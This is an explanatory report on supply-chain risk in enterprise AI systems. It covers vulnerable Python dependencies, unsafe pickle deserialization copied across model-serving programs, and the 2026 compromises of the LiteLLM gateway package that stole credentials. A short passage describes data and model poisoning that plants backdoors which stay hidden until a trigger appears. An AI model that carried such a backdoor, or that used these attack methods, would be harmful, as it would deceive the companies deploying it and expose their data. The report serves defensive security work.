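# Upstream vulnerabilities in enterprise foundation models: open-source software, model files and training data

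## What does an enterprise's AI model depend on?

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise documents and write code, but few build the whole system themselves. Other organisations usually trained the model, collected the text it learned from and wrote much of the software around it. Security specialists call these components and their makers the supply chain, as in manufacturing. They describe what goes into a system as upstream of it and what is built on it as downstream.

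An upstream flaw can become the deploying company's problem even though nobody there made it and often nobody could have found it. This is pressing because models are reused so widely. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, hosted over 2.5 million of them in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

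NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that AI is software. It therefore inherits the weaknesses of any program that relies on other people's code. Unlike ordinary software, it also depends on collected data and on models that someone else trained.

### Some terms

A dependency is a component that software needs to run. Developers usually fetch dependencies from a registry, a public service that distributes packages of code. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and model hubs such as Hugging Face distribute models and datasets in the same way.

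Suppose the developers of a support chatbot list one package, a library for calling language models, in their requirements file. That library needs a second package to send requests over the web, and the second needs a third to interpret web addresses. The installer fetches all three. The developers never chose the third package, which is called a transitive dependency, and may not know its name, but its code runs with the same permissions as their own.

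Models form chains too, when one person fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller dataset), a second fine-tunes the result, and so on. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced such chains on Hugging Face in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They found the libraries behind an application fairly easy to identify, because developers list them in machine-readable files. For models and datasets, they had to rely largely on what uploaders chose to write in their descriptions.

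### One request, traced back

A claims handler at an insurance company asks an in-house assistant to summarise a file. The assistant runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. The insurer has fine-tuned the model on old claims and hosts it on its own servers.

The request first reaches the application, which the insurer's own developers wrote. The application looks up the claim in a database, adds its text to the handler's question and passes both on. Much of the application's code still comes from PyPI, often including an orchestration library that passes data between the model, the documents and any tools. Since the application can access customer records, malicious code in any of its packages may be able to access them too.

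The next component is a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and its models. It routes each request to a model, counts usage and stores the secret keys for any outside providers. Companies buy gateways from vendors or install open-source ones such as LiteLLM, whose published package attackers have compromised. A faulty gateway can leak prompts and keys from every application that uses it.

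Serving software then loads the model into the memory of specialised processors and computes the answer. Cloud providers run their own serving software, while companies that host models themselves often get it from open-source projects, through a registry or as a container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run). A flaw in this software can give an outsider control of the server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries endorsed, warns that critical vulnerabilities in major AI frameworks can lead to the theft of access tokens or to full remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on the machine remotely. Attackers can also target the drivers and firmware of AI processors.

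The serving software loads a model file, which holds the weights, the numbers that training produced. The file usually comes with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Whoever trained or adapted the model saves it to a file, a step called serialization, and uploads it to a hub. Loading it back is called deserialization. Some file formats hold only numbers and labels, but others can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists tampered weights, malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights), unsafe model code and manipulated tokenizers among the dangers at this stage. A safer file format prevents code from running at loading but does not protect against tampered weights.

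The remaining layers were used only in building the model, but they still affect its output through the weights. The insurer assembled its fine-tuning data from closed claims, and it may have added a public dataset from a hub or examples from a labelling contractor. Errors in that data can cause errors in the claims handler's summaries. The model can also retain private details, which is why AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises companies to classify a fine-tuned model at the highest sensitivity level of the data behind it. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that the original developer trained into the model.

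The fine-tuned model depends on a base model, which here means the model the insurer started from. Its maker may be a large developer that pretrained it (gave it its first and broadest training) or a stranger who adapted someone else's model and uploaded the result. NIST notes that a small number of foundation models support a diverse range of applications, so a weakness in one of them can affect many otherwise unrelated products and users.

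Training code is the software that turns data into weights. The base model's developer wrote some of it and took the rest from the same registries everyone uses. The insurer never runs the developer's training code, so a bug in it affects the insurer only if it corrupted the weights or let an intruder change them. But the insurer does run training code when it fine-tunes the model. That code has access to its claims records, and a vulnerable library is as dangerous there as it would be in the application.

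The pretraining data is at the far end of the chain, and developers commonly scrape it from a wide range of public sources. The insurer therefore depends on the people who wrote those web pages and code repositories, though neither side knows it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so what a developer downloads depends on who controls the sites that day. Inaccurate or malicious text in the pretraining data can affect the answers of every model built on it.

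### Code, behaviour and disclosure

The effect of an upstream flaw often matters more to a company than the layer it is in. The Australian guidance lists exposed training data, degraded function and the execution of malicious code as possible effects.

Unwanted code is the most familiar of these problems. A malicious package or an unsafe model file starts a process on the company's machine that can read files, steal credentials or open an outside network connection. Security teams have tools developed over decades for this problem, and they know how to look for the traces it leaves, such as a new process, an odd network address or a changed file.

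When a flaw changes the model's behaviour, those traces may be missing. The server runs the correct software and the model still returns text, but the text is wrong or biased, or serves somebody else's purpose. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security and language models, contrasts attacks on the web's software supply chain, which inject executable malware, with attacks on a language model's supply chain, which modify the model. This is accurate for poisoned models but too simple for the supply chain as a whole, because a single file from a hub can contain both executable malware and a modified model.

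A leaking gateway exposes current prompts and keys, which for the insurer would expose current claims. A model can also leak its training data. An outsider who prompts it skilfully may recover passages of that data or establish that a particular record was in it, which would expose the insurer's old claims.

These effects can lead to one another. Code running on a server can read data, and NIST mentions that a model with altered behaviour can lead to unsafe code if it suggests code to programmers. The effects also depend largely on what the system around the model can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent (a system that acts through tools) that has permission to write to a database.

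### Accidents and planted flaws

Most software flaws are mistakes. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The programme catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities and gives each a CVE ID, so that suppliers, scanners and customers can all use the same identifier for the same flaw. An accidental vulnerability may remain in a package for years before anyone exploits it, and the usual remedy is to install a corrected version.

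Mislabelled or unrepresentative records make a model worse even when no attacker is involved. The Australian guidance treats such data as a supply-chain risk but explicitly describes it as "not an intentional attack".

Attackers can plant flaws in several ways. In a package compromise, they release malicious code under a trusted package's name. In data poisoning, they place material in training data to change what the model learns. They can also alter the weights or the training process directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. Either kind of poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, so it may well pass a customer's routine tests.

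Companies are advised to update promptly to fix known bugs, but a prompt update can also bring in malicious code if an attacker has compromised the package. To reduce that risk, teams can pin a dependency, which means fixing it to an exact version, ideally together with a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). Pinning can also leave old bugs in place, so teams have to review their pins. A hash shows only that a copy matches what the source published, so it cannot reveal changes made before publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre says of data.

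Known vulnerabilities in models and datasets have been tracked much less systematically than those in software libraries. Ma and colleagues could query a public vulnerability database for known problems in libraries. They found no standardised public equivalent for models, datasets or user-uploaded applications, so they searched user discussions instead.

### Four ways to obtain a model

If the insurer had bought its assistant or used a model over the internet, it would have handled fewer of these layers itself. AWS has a scheme for its own customers that sorts these options by how much of the model and its data the customer owns, from consumer chat services to models that a company trains from scratch. The scheme has no separate category for a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged. Supply-chain analysis needs that category because the company becomes responsible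 for the serving software and the model file.

The table compares four arrangements. "Controls" means the company can choose, check and replace the component, even if others wrote it. "Sees" means it can inspect the component but had no say in how others made it. "Trusts" means it depends on the supplier's word and whatever outside testing can reveal.

| Layer | Model through a provider's API | Self-hosted open-weight model | Open-weight model that the company fine-tuned and hosts | Model inside a purchased product |
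|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application and its packages | Controls | Controls | Controls | Trusts |
| Gateway | Controls its own, trusts the provider's | Controls | Controls | Trusts |
| Serving software | Trusts | Controls | Controls | Trusts |
| Model file | Trusts | Controls | Controls | Trusts |
| Fine-tuning data | Trusts | Sees if public, otherwise trusts | Controls its own; sees or trusts earlier rounds | Trusts |
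| Base model | Trusts | Sees the weights, trusts the making | Sees the weights, trusts the making | Trusts |
| Training code | Trusts | Sees if public, otherwise trusts | Controls it for its own run; sees or trusts the rest | Trusts |
| Pretraining data | Trusts | Sees if public, otherwise trusts | Sees if public, otherwise trusts | Trusts |

An API (application programming interface) lets the company's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The company has no model server to patch or model file to check, but its prompts go to the provider, which may replace the model without changing its name unless it offers fixed versions. Fine-tuning through a provider's service is mostly similar, since the company supplies the data and the provider controls nearly everything else.

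A company that hosts its own model has a copy that stays the same until someone changes it, and it can test that copy for as long as it likes. Seeing the weights is of limited help in finding a planted behaviour, because nobody can simply read one off an enormous array of numbers. The company also inherits every bug in the serving software. A company that downloads a good model but neglects the server around it is probably worse off than a customer of a competent API provider.

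In AWS's division of responsibility for a purchased product, the customer controls its own data, and the provider controls the application, the training data and the model. The vendor may be calling another firm's API, which makes the customer dependent on a supplier it has no contract with. The customer can manage these dependencies mostly through procurement. The Australian guidance recommends audit rights, security requirements in the contract, and inventories of the product's software, models and data. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry coalition CoSAI, adds the principle that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The insurer would then know whom to call after a failure, but it would have no better view of the component beforehand.

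Under each arrangement, the company still controls much of its exposure, meaning the harm that an upstream flaw could do to its deployment. A flawed model can do far less harm in an assistant that reads one claim at a time and cannot change anything than in one that can search every customer's record and approve payments.

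## How do known flaws in software packages reach a model deployment?

Most flaws in open-source packages reach a company through ordinary installation, without an attacker doing anything. Suppose a volunteer makes a mistake in version 1.0 of a package that handles images. Later versions keep the mistake because each builds on the one before. A year later, the developers of a model-serving program add the package to their requirements file. The insurer from the previous section installs that program, and its servers now contain a flaw that nobody knows about.

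Eventually somebody finds the flaw. The package's maintainers release a corrected version and a public database lists the flaw, usually with a CVE ID, though either can happen first. A dependency scanner compares the names and versions of a company's packages with such databases, so it can't report the flaw until one of them lists it. The corrected version then has to pass through the same chain. If the serving program pins the old version, the insurer may have to wait for the program's developers to change the pin, and then install the update.

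Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, measured how long these steps take. They looked up the packages used in 52 open-source language-model projects and found 890 recorded vulnerabilities. The median time from the first flawed release to public disclosure was 56.2 months. Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws by disclosure. They fixed another 28% a median of 25 days after disclosure and never fixed the rest. Going back to an older version in the meantime often doesn't help, because in the median vulnerable package 87.5% of versions had at least one flaw.

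The model projects took a median of 11 days to adopt a corrected version, although one took 502. The median makes the projects look faster than they are because it leaves out those that never updated, and only nine of the 52 had merged any vulnerability-related change. Attackers can exploit the delay, since the notes for a new release often describe the flaw it fixes.

### Flaws in model repositories

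Liu and colleagues began with 72 models from an earlier literature review, kept those whose code they could find on GitHub, and added seven popular models from web searches. They found that the code imports 482 packages. Of these, 94 belong to Python's standard library, which comes with the language rather than from a registry, and the other 388 are third-party packages.

The 890 vulnerabilities are all those on record for those packages, whether or not a project used a flawed version. Three packages account for 632 of them: TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework; Django, a framework for building websites; and Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. More than three-quarters of the projects use PyTorch, a rival to TensorFlow, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical project contains.

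It also weakens the study's best-known finding, which compares 56.2 months with the 39 months that Alfadel and colleagues measured across 698 Python packages. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI packages may get less scrutiny, but TensorFlow and Django are well known. One package with many flaws of similar age can also shift a median considerably, and a single TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws. AI packages may well keep their flaws for longer, but this comparison is weak evidence that they do.

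The study's other widely quoted figure is that 75.8% of projects with dependency files (25 of 33) include a vulnerable version. Elsewhere, the paper puts the number of projects with such files at 30, which would raise the share to 83%. The 25 projects are 48% of all 52 projects.

The test for "vulnerable" was also broad. If a project accepted a range of versions, Liu and colleagues counted it as vulnerable whenever the range included a flawed one. An installer that may choose any version from 2.0 upwards normally takes the newest, which may have no known flaw. Exact pins are better evidence because the project gets the version it names. Of these pins, 19.8% pointed to a vulnerable version, compared with 28.5% of ranges. StarCoder, a model for writing code, had pinned flawed versions of two packages, including Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. But the test covered only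 packages that the projects list themselves, and checking transitive dependencies as well would probably have found more flawed versions.

Age is perhaps the larger problem. The average project dates from 2021, or from 2019 for one older family of models. Many of these repositories accompany research papers, and their creators have little reason to maintain them after publication. A company that downloads such a model may run it with current libraries and never use the old requirements file.

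*PyPitfall* (2025), a much larger survey of Python, finds a far lower rate. Of the 378,573 PyPI packages it covers, 4,655, or 1.2%, explicitly require packages with known vulnerabilities. The two rates are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI projects are sixty times worse. Requiring a flawed package is a narrower test than accepting a range of versions that includes a flawed one, and a small utility on PyPI usually has far fewer dependencies than a language model's code.

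### Flaws in finished applications

Ma and colleagues studied newer software that is closer to what a company might deploy. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face in July 2025 and traced their dependencies to the end of each chain. The developers had listed 6,089 libraries, counting different versions separately, and these brought in another 2,773, for a total of 8,862. Nearly half of the chains were seven levels deep, and the deepest had fifteen levels.

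Matching the libraries against vulnerability databases revealed 1,229 recorded flaws, 207 of them critical. About 49% of the applications depended on at least one vulnerable library, and a few depended on more than 35. Pillow, a general-purpose image library, had the most critical flaws, ahead of LangChain, an orchestration library made for language models. A security team that checks only the packages with an obvious connection to AI would therefore miss many of these flaws.

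Corrected versions existed for 1,152 of the 1,229 flaws. Around 70% of the affected applications could have reduced their risk by updating, which suggests that neglect is a bigger cause than a shortage of fixes. But the applications are public demos, and nearly two-thirds had 50 likes or fewer. A company that patches its software routinely should do better, unless its developers start from a demo and keep the demo's requirements file.

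The study also recorded 325 problems with models, 50 with applications and only 18 with datasets. (The four categories add up to 1,622, not the 1,555 that Ma and colleagues give as the total.) These counts make libraries look like by far the most dangerous part of the supply chain and datasets the safest. The study covered more libraries (8,862) than datasets (2,474), but that explains only a small part of the gap in recorded problems.

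The lack of a vulnerability database for datasets probably explains most of it. Ma and colleagues searched Hugging Face discussions for words such as "security" and "privacy" and found only 29 candidates, which they checked by hand. Of the 18 they kept, ten were loading problems, such as a file that would not parse, and eight were quality problems, including noise and wrong labels. None was a report of deliberate poisoning, but an ordinary user would have little chance of noticing poisoning.

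The method was also noisy. Across applications, models and datasets, fewer than 9% of the posts that matched the keywords described a real risk. In one case that the study presents as a model "hallucination", the model sometimes returned an empty answer.

### What security advisories describe

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories, which are notices that tell users about a flaw and its fix. The advisories dated from January 2025 to January 2026 and mentioned language-model components. The study found no new kind of programming mistake. The most common mistakes let an attacker insert code or commands into a program's input, or make the program deserialize data it should not trust.

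In Liu and colleagues' older and broader collection, the most common type of flaw was denial of service, where an attacker makes a program crash or stall. Many of those flaws were in machine-learning frameworks, which also had numerous memory errors. The newer advisories often concern agent frameworks and serving programs, which pass text between users, models and tools that can execute commands. A flaw in this software is more likely to give an attacker control of the machine. This may explain the difference between the two studies, but they also used different databases and selection methods.

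Shifat and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 advisories using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. They labelled 44 of the advisories "supply chain". The label covers ordinary bugs in plugins, orchestration libraries and other components that people build on, so it does not imply sabotage. Command injection was the weakness that most often accompanied it.

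Updating does not always solve the problem. When Shifat and colleagues collected their data, 30 of the 162 advisories for PyPI packages and 18 of the 96 for npm, the main JavaScript registry, had no fix. Finding the relevant advisories also takes work, because GitHub's advisory format has no field for whether a flaw involves a language model. The researchers had to sort 133 packages by hand and found that 33 had little to do with language models. To follow advisories for its AI systems, a company needs a list of the packages they use, including transitive ones.

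An accurate advisory can still omit how an attack would reach the system. A flaw in spacy-llm, a package that adds language models to text-processing software, allowed a prompt template to run code on the server. The flaw's official classification, code injection, is correct, but a developer who reads only that label wouldn't know to check prompt templates.

### Flaws that spread by copying

Dependency scanners look for package names and version numbers. If a programmer copies a file from another project, the code arrives without either.

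Oligo Security's November 2025 report *ShadowMQ* describes the same insecure messaging code in six model-serving programs. Oligo sells software that detects such flaws, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming, but several of the projects made fixes, which supports the core of its account.

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that exchange messages. The six programs used a messaging library called ZeroMQ and turned incoming messages back into Python objects with pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. Pickle data contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python executes them when it loads the data, according to CERT/CC, a US-sponsored centre that coordinates vulnerability reports. The programs did not check who had sent a message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

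Oligo reported the flaw to the projects and gives this account of their responses:

| Program | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with a safer format |
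| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research program | None given | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |
| SGLang | None given | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published |

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) names the flaw in Meta's software as the root cause, which goes further than Oligo's evidence. Meta's was the first case Oligo found, but Oligo gives no example of another project copying Meta's code. Some programmers may have made the same mistake independently, since ZeroMQ's Python library provides the unsafe step as a ready-made function.

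An advisory for vLLM lists versions of vLLM, so a scanner that finds SGLang on a server won't flag the flawed code copied into it until someone discovers the copy and publishes a separate advisory. Fixing the original code doesn't automatically fix the copy either. The insurer could therefore install every update its scanner recommends and still run the flawed code.

Such a problem can persist after a fix, as it did in SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC disclosed two more flaws of this type in other parts of the program, both fixed in version 0.5.10. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) followed on 16 July, with no patch available. Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six further flaws, also without patches. One of them bypassed a filter that the developers had added to block dangerous pickle data. The developers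 had begun to replace pickle, but SGLang still used it for internal messages by default. Nobody has shown that these later flaws came from copied code, but they suggest that repairing one file was not enough when the whole program used pickle unsafely.

It is hard to say how many companies this put at risk. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and says some clearly belonged to working model servers. But ZeroMQ has many other uses, and an open connection carries this risk only if the program behind it loads untrusted pickle data.

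Packages can also contain copies of entire libraries. Python packages often include code compiled from languages such as C, and a requirements file names the package but not the libraries inside it. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) describes a way to trace function calls from Python into this compiled code. The researchers found 39 packages that bundled a vulnerable library and could call its flawed function. Together, these packages were downloaded more than 47 million times a month.

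### When a vulnerable version is not exploitable

That last study checked whether flaws were reachable, which most counts of vulnerabilities leave out. A flaw is reachable if some chain of function calls leads from a program's own code to the flawed code. If the insurer's assistant uses an image package only to resize pictures, it may never call a flawed function that draws text on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured potential exposure and did not confirm that anyone could exploit the flaws.

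Reachable code may still be safe from attack if the feature an attack needs is off or if outsiders can't send the code any data. For example, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the official CVE record, the messaging flaw in vLLM affects only an older engine called V0, and only when a company splits a model across several machines in a particular way. V0 has been off by default since vLLM 0.8.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 8.0 out of 10, but a company that runs vLLM on one server with the default settings is not vulnerable to it, even if a scanner flags its version number.

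Oligo lists the flaw as fixed because the newer engine is now the default. The maintainers chose not to repair the older engine, V0, because the change would have been invasive and they did not expect the risky arrangement to be common. They advise anyone who uses it to keep the machines on a secure network. Oligo's label would therefore mislead a company that had deliberately kept V0.

Checking reachability can remove a large share of a scanner's alerts. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), a study of scanning based on software inventories, applied an automated reachability check to 121 reported vulnerabilities in 12 popular projects written in Go and confirmed only 31. The check eliminated 90% of the reports for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program.

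The study used Go because Go's vulnerability database records which functions are flawed, in machine-readable form. Most advisories elsewhere list only the package and the affected versions, so someone has to find the flawed function by hand before a tool can look for calls to it. The same check therefore takes much more work for the Python packages that most AI systems use, and there is no good reason to assume it would rule out the same proportion of alerts.

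Python is also hard to analyse. A static tool, which reads code without running it, can miss a function or module that the program chooses only while it runs. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites earlier work on OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which tests executed the vulnerable code behind 11 alerts even though static analysis had judged the dependency unused. In two evaluations of another tool, Eclipse Steady, researchers needed to combine several techniques, including running tests, to establish 7.9% and 11.7% of the reachable cases. The result also depends on where the analysis starts, so a tool that begins with the insurer's chat page may miss code that only an overnight batch job uses.

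A company can therefore reasonably use reachability to decide which updates to install first, but a finding that a flaw is unreachable in a Python program is a weak reason to skip the update. Such findings also go out of date. If the insurer moved an old V0 installation of vLLM from its single server to several machines, a flaw that it had correctly ignored could become exploitable without any change in the package's version.

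## What happens when attackers take over a package that AI systems use?

An update can contain malicious code instead of a fix. This happened twice in 2026 to users of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway. Each time, attackers used the package's real name to publish a version that stole credentials from machines that installed it.

According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers usually upload malware as a new package, often with a name similar to a popular one, and hope that somebody installs it. The LiteLLM malware was harder to avoid because users had requested the right package from the right registry. People download LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times in a typical week.

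### March: a stolen publishing key

The March attack started with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua had disclosed an earlier attack on 1 March and spent a few days replacing its credentials. Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that it did not revoke the old credentials all at once, so the attacker could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones.

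On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), so projects that asked for an older version by its label could receive the malicious one.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated steps that test, package and publish the software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses in this pipeline: it did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent keys for publishing to PyPI and to Docker registries, which distribute container images. Trivy only needed to read LiteLLM's code, but it could also read these keys.

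TeamPCP used the PyPI key to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. It didn't need to change LiteLLM's source code or use its release process.

The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads every time it starts, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Any Python program in the same environment could then set off the theft, even one that never used LiteLLM. PyPI describes the malware as running on installation, but the added file ran the next time Python started, which on a build server may be only seconds later.

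The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a component that could download more code later, and it tried to spread across Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that jointly run a company's programs.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the forecasting company FutureSearch, found his computer frozen shortly after he started Python. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware launched a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. The attackers responded by flooding the public discussion of the problem with automated comments and closing it from maintainers'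 accounts, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026).

The two organisations that dealt with the releases disagree about how long they were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it quarantined the package, which stopped people from installing it. PyPI's figure is much more credible, because McMahon discovered the malware at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload, and Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says the releases were available for at least two hours.

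The download count also supports PyPI's account that the two versions were available for longer than 40 minutes. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of them, which would be nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM. Over the longer period, 119,000 is a little under half of the expected installations, and PyPI infers that 40–50% of installations had no pinned version and took the newest one. This estimate is rough because it relies on a weekly average.

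### October: a hijacked release process

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after the March attack, but the changes did not prevent a second attack on 21 October. *April Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes separate environments for different stages of the build. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German report on the second attack, mentions signed Docker images, a way to publish to PyPI without permanent keys, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release.

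LiteLLM's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to a master key exposed in a public repository in May. The key gave access to an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. LiteLLM's staff noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation. *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that they never revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October.

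The platform's agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. To do this, they needed a GitHub token, a credential that software uses in place of a password. The platform held a token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository, although LiteLLM could have created one with limited rights. The attacker took this token, then stole similar tokens from two engineers by adding instructions to the build pipeline.

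LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule earlier in the week of the attack so that engineers could send customers daily fixes. After the change, any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. The attacker also used the owner's token to switch off a protection against unauthorised changes and to make the release instructions fetch code from a lookalike repository, whose address differed from the real one by a single hyphen.

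In March, the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's release process. This time, LiteLLM said, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

Early news reports give a different explanation. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, and Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) repeats that account. LiteLLM has since said that some of its first statements were inaccurate or incomplete, and now refers readers to Jensen and Wang.

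The new malware also used Python's startup files, a method analysed for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). Even listing installed packages with pip, the standard tool, could trigger the malware, because pip is itself a Python program. LiteLLM therefore advised people to delete the malicious files without starting Python and preferably to rebuild the whole environment.

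Several security companies detected the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. On Docker Hub, the most widely used container registry, labels including "latest" pointed to a malicious image for more than two and a half hours.

### Why attackers want a gateway's credentials

A gateway stores the keys for a company's outside model providers, so an attacker who controls it can steal them all at once. The gateway may also run on a machine with credentials for the insurer's cloud account or customer databases. The October malware tried to read the database in which LiteLLM stores provider keys, but researchers at the security company Socket cautioned that this doesn't prove it succeeded in any particular deployment.

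Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that the LiteLLM package is present in 36% of cloud environments, a figure based on data from Wiz's own cloud-security business.

Thieves can make money from stolen AI keys without breaking into anything else. In LLMjacking, they run models on a victim's account or sell access to it, and the victim gets the bill. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that, in a separate breach, attackers stole keys from customers of Railway, a company that hosts applications, and ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges. They had searched specifically for stored values whose names matched AI providers' keys. Amazon and Google began to refund the charges, but the model marketplace OpenRouter applied its no-refund policy. Railway said it would cover any charges the providers would not refund.

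Attackers can also use credentials from build servers to compromise more packages. If the insurer published its own software, malware on its build server might steal the keys used to publish it. PyPI describes this as a cycle in which attackers use credentials from one project's users to compromise the next project. The March attack spread this way from Trivy to LiteLLM, and the same exposed credentials also led to malicious releases of telnyx, an unrelated package on PyPI.

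### What is known about the victims

A download shows only that someone fetched the file, so the 119,000 downloads in March do not equal 119,000 victims. One build server may download the same package dozens of times a day, and security researchers download malicious releases to study them. The count can also be too low, because a company may download a package once, keep a copy on an internal server and install it on hundreds of machines. PyPI's figures also exclude downloads of Docker images.

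The stolen data itself provides better evidence for March. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock obtained an archive of 433,909 files. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build servers to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, used a separate dataset and put the number of exposed organisations at nearly 2,500.

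CloudSEK stressed that it had counted exposed organisations, not confirmed breaches. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said he had verified the data with several victims, so there is little doubt that the theft was real. What the thieves did with most of the credentials is unknown.

The domain count is uncertain too. One set of files contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names pointed to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other files contained passwords or keys with no indication of their owner. A company therefore can't assume it is safe just because nobody has contacted it.

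Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads for October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, writes that the attack is "believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", which seems to rest on that estimate and has the same problem. But there is direct evidence of some harm. About four and a half hours after the malware first sent out data, Wiz saw the attacker test stolen Amazon credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the users and permissions in the victim's account.

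As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Stolen credentials were in use, so there are certainly victims, but their number and losses are not public. Australian police have charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack. The October attacker was still unidentified when Martin's article appeared.

### Earlier attacks on AI packages

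PyTorch suffered this kind of attack before LiteLLM did. In December 2022, attackers targeted its development versions, known as nightly builds. Head Topics' *LiteLLM 해킹 사고, AI 연동 도구 공급망 보건의 위험성 증대*, a Korean news summary, reports that they published a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's dependencies and tried to steal information from users' machines. An installer that searches more than one source can choose the wrong package if two sources offer the same name, so the attackers did not need PyTorch's publishing keys.

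In December 2024, attackers compromised the official Ultralytics package, software for recognising objects in images, and used it to distribute a program that mined cryptocurrency. They got in through the project's automated workflows on GitHub, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies*. GitHub workflows sometimes insert text from outsiders, such as the title of a proposed change, into a command. If that text contains a command, the build server may run it.

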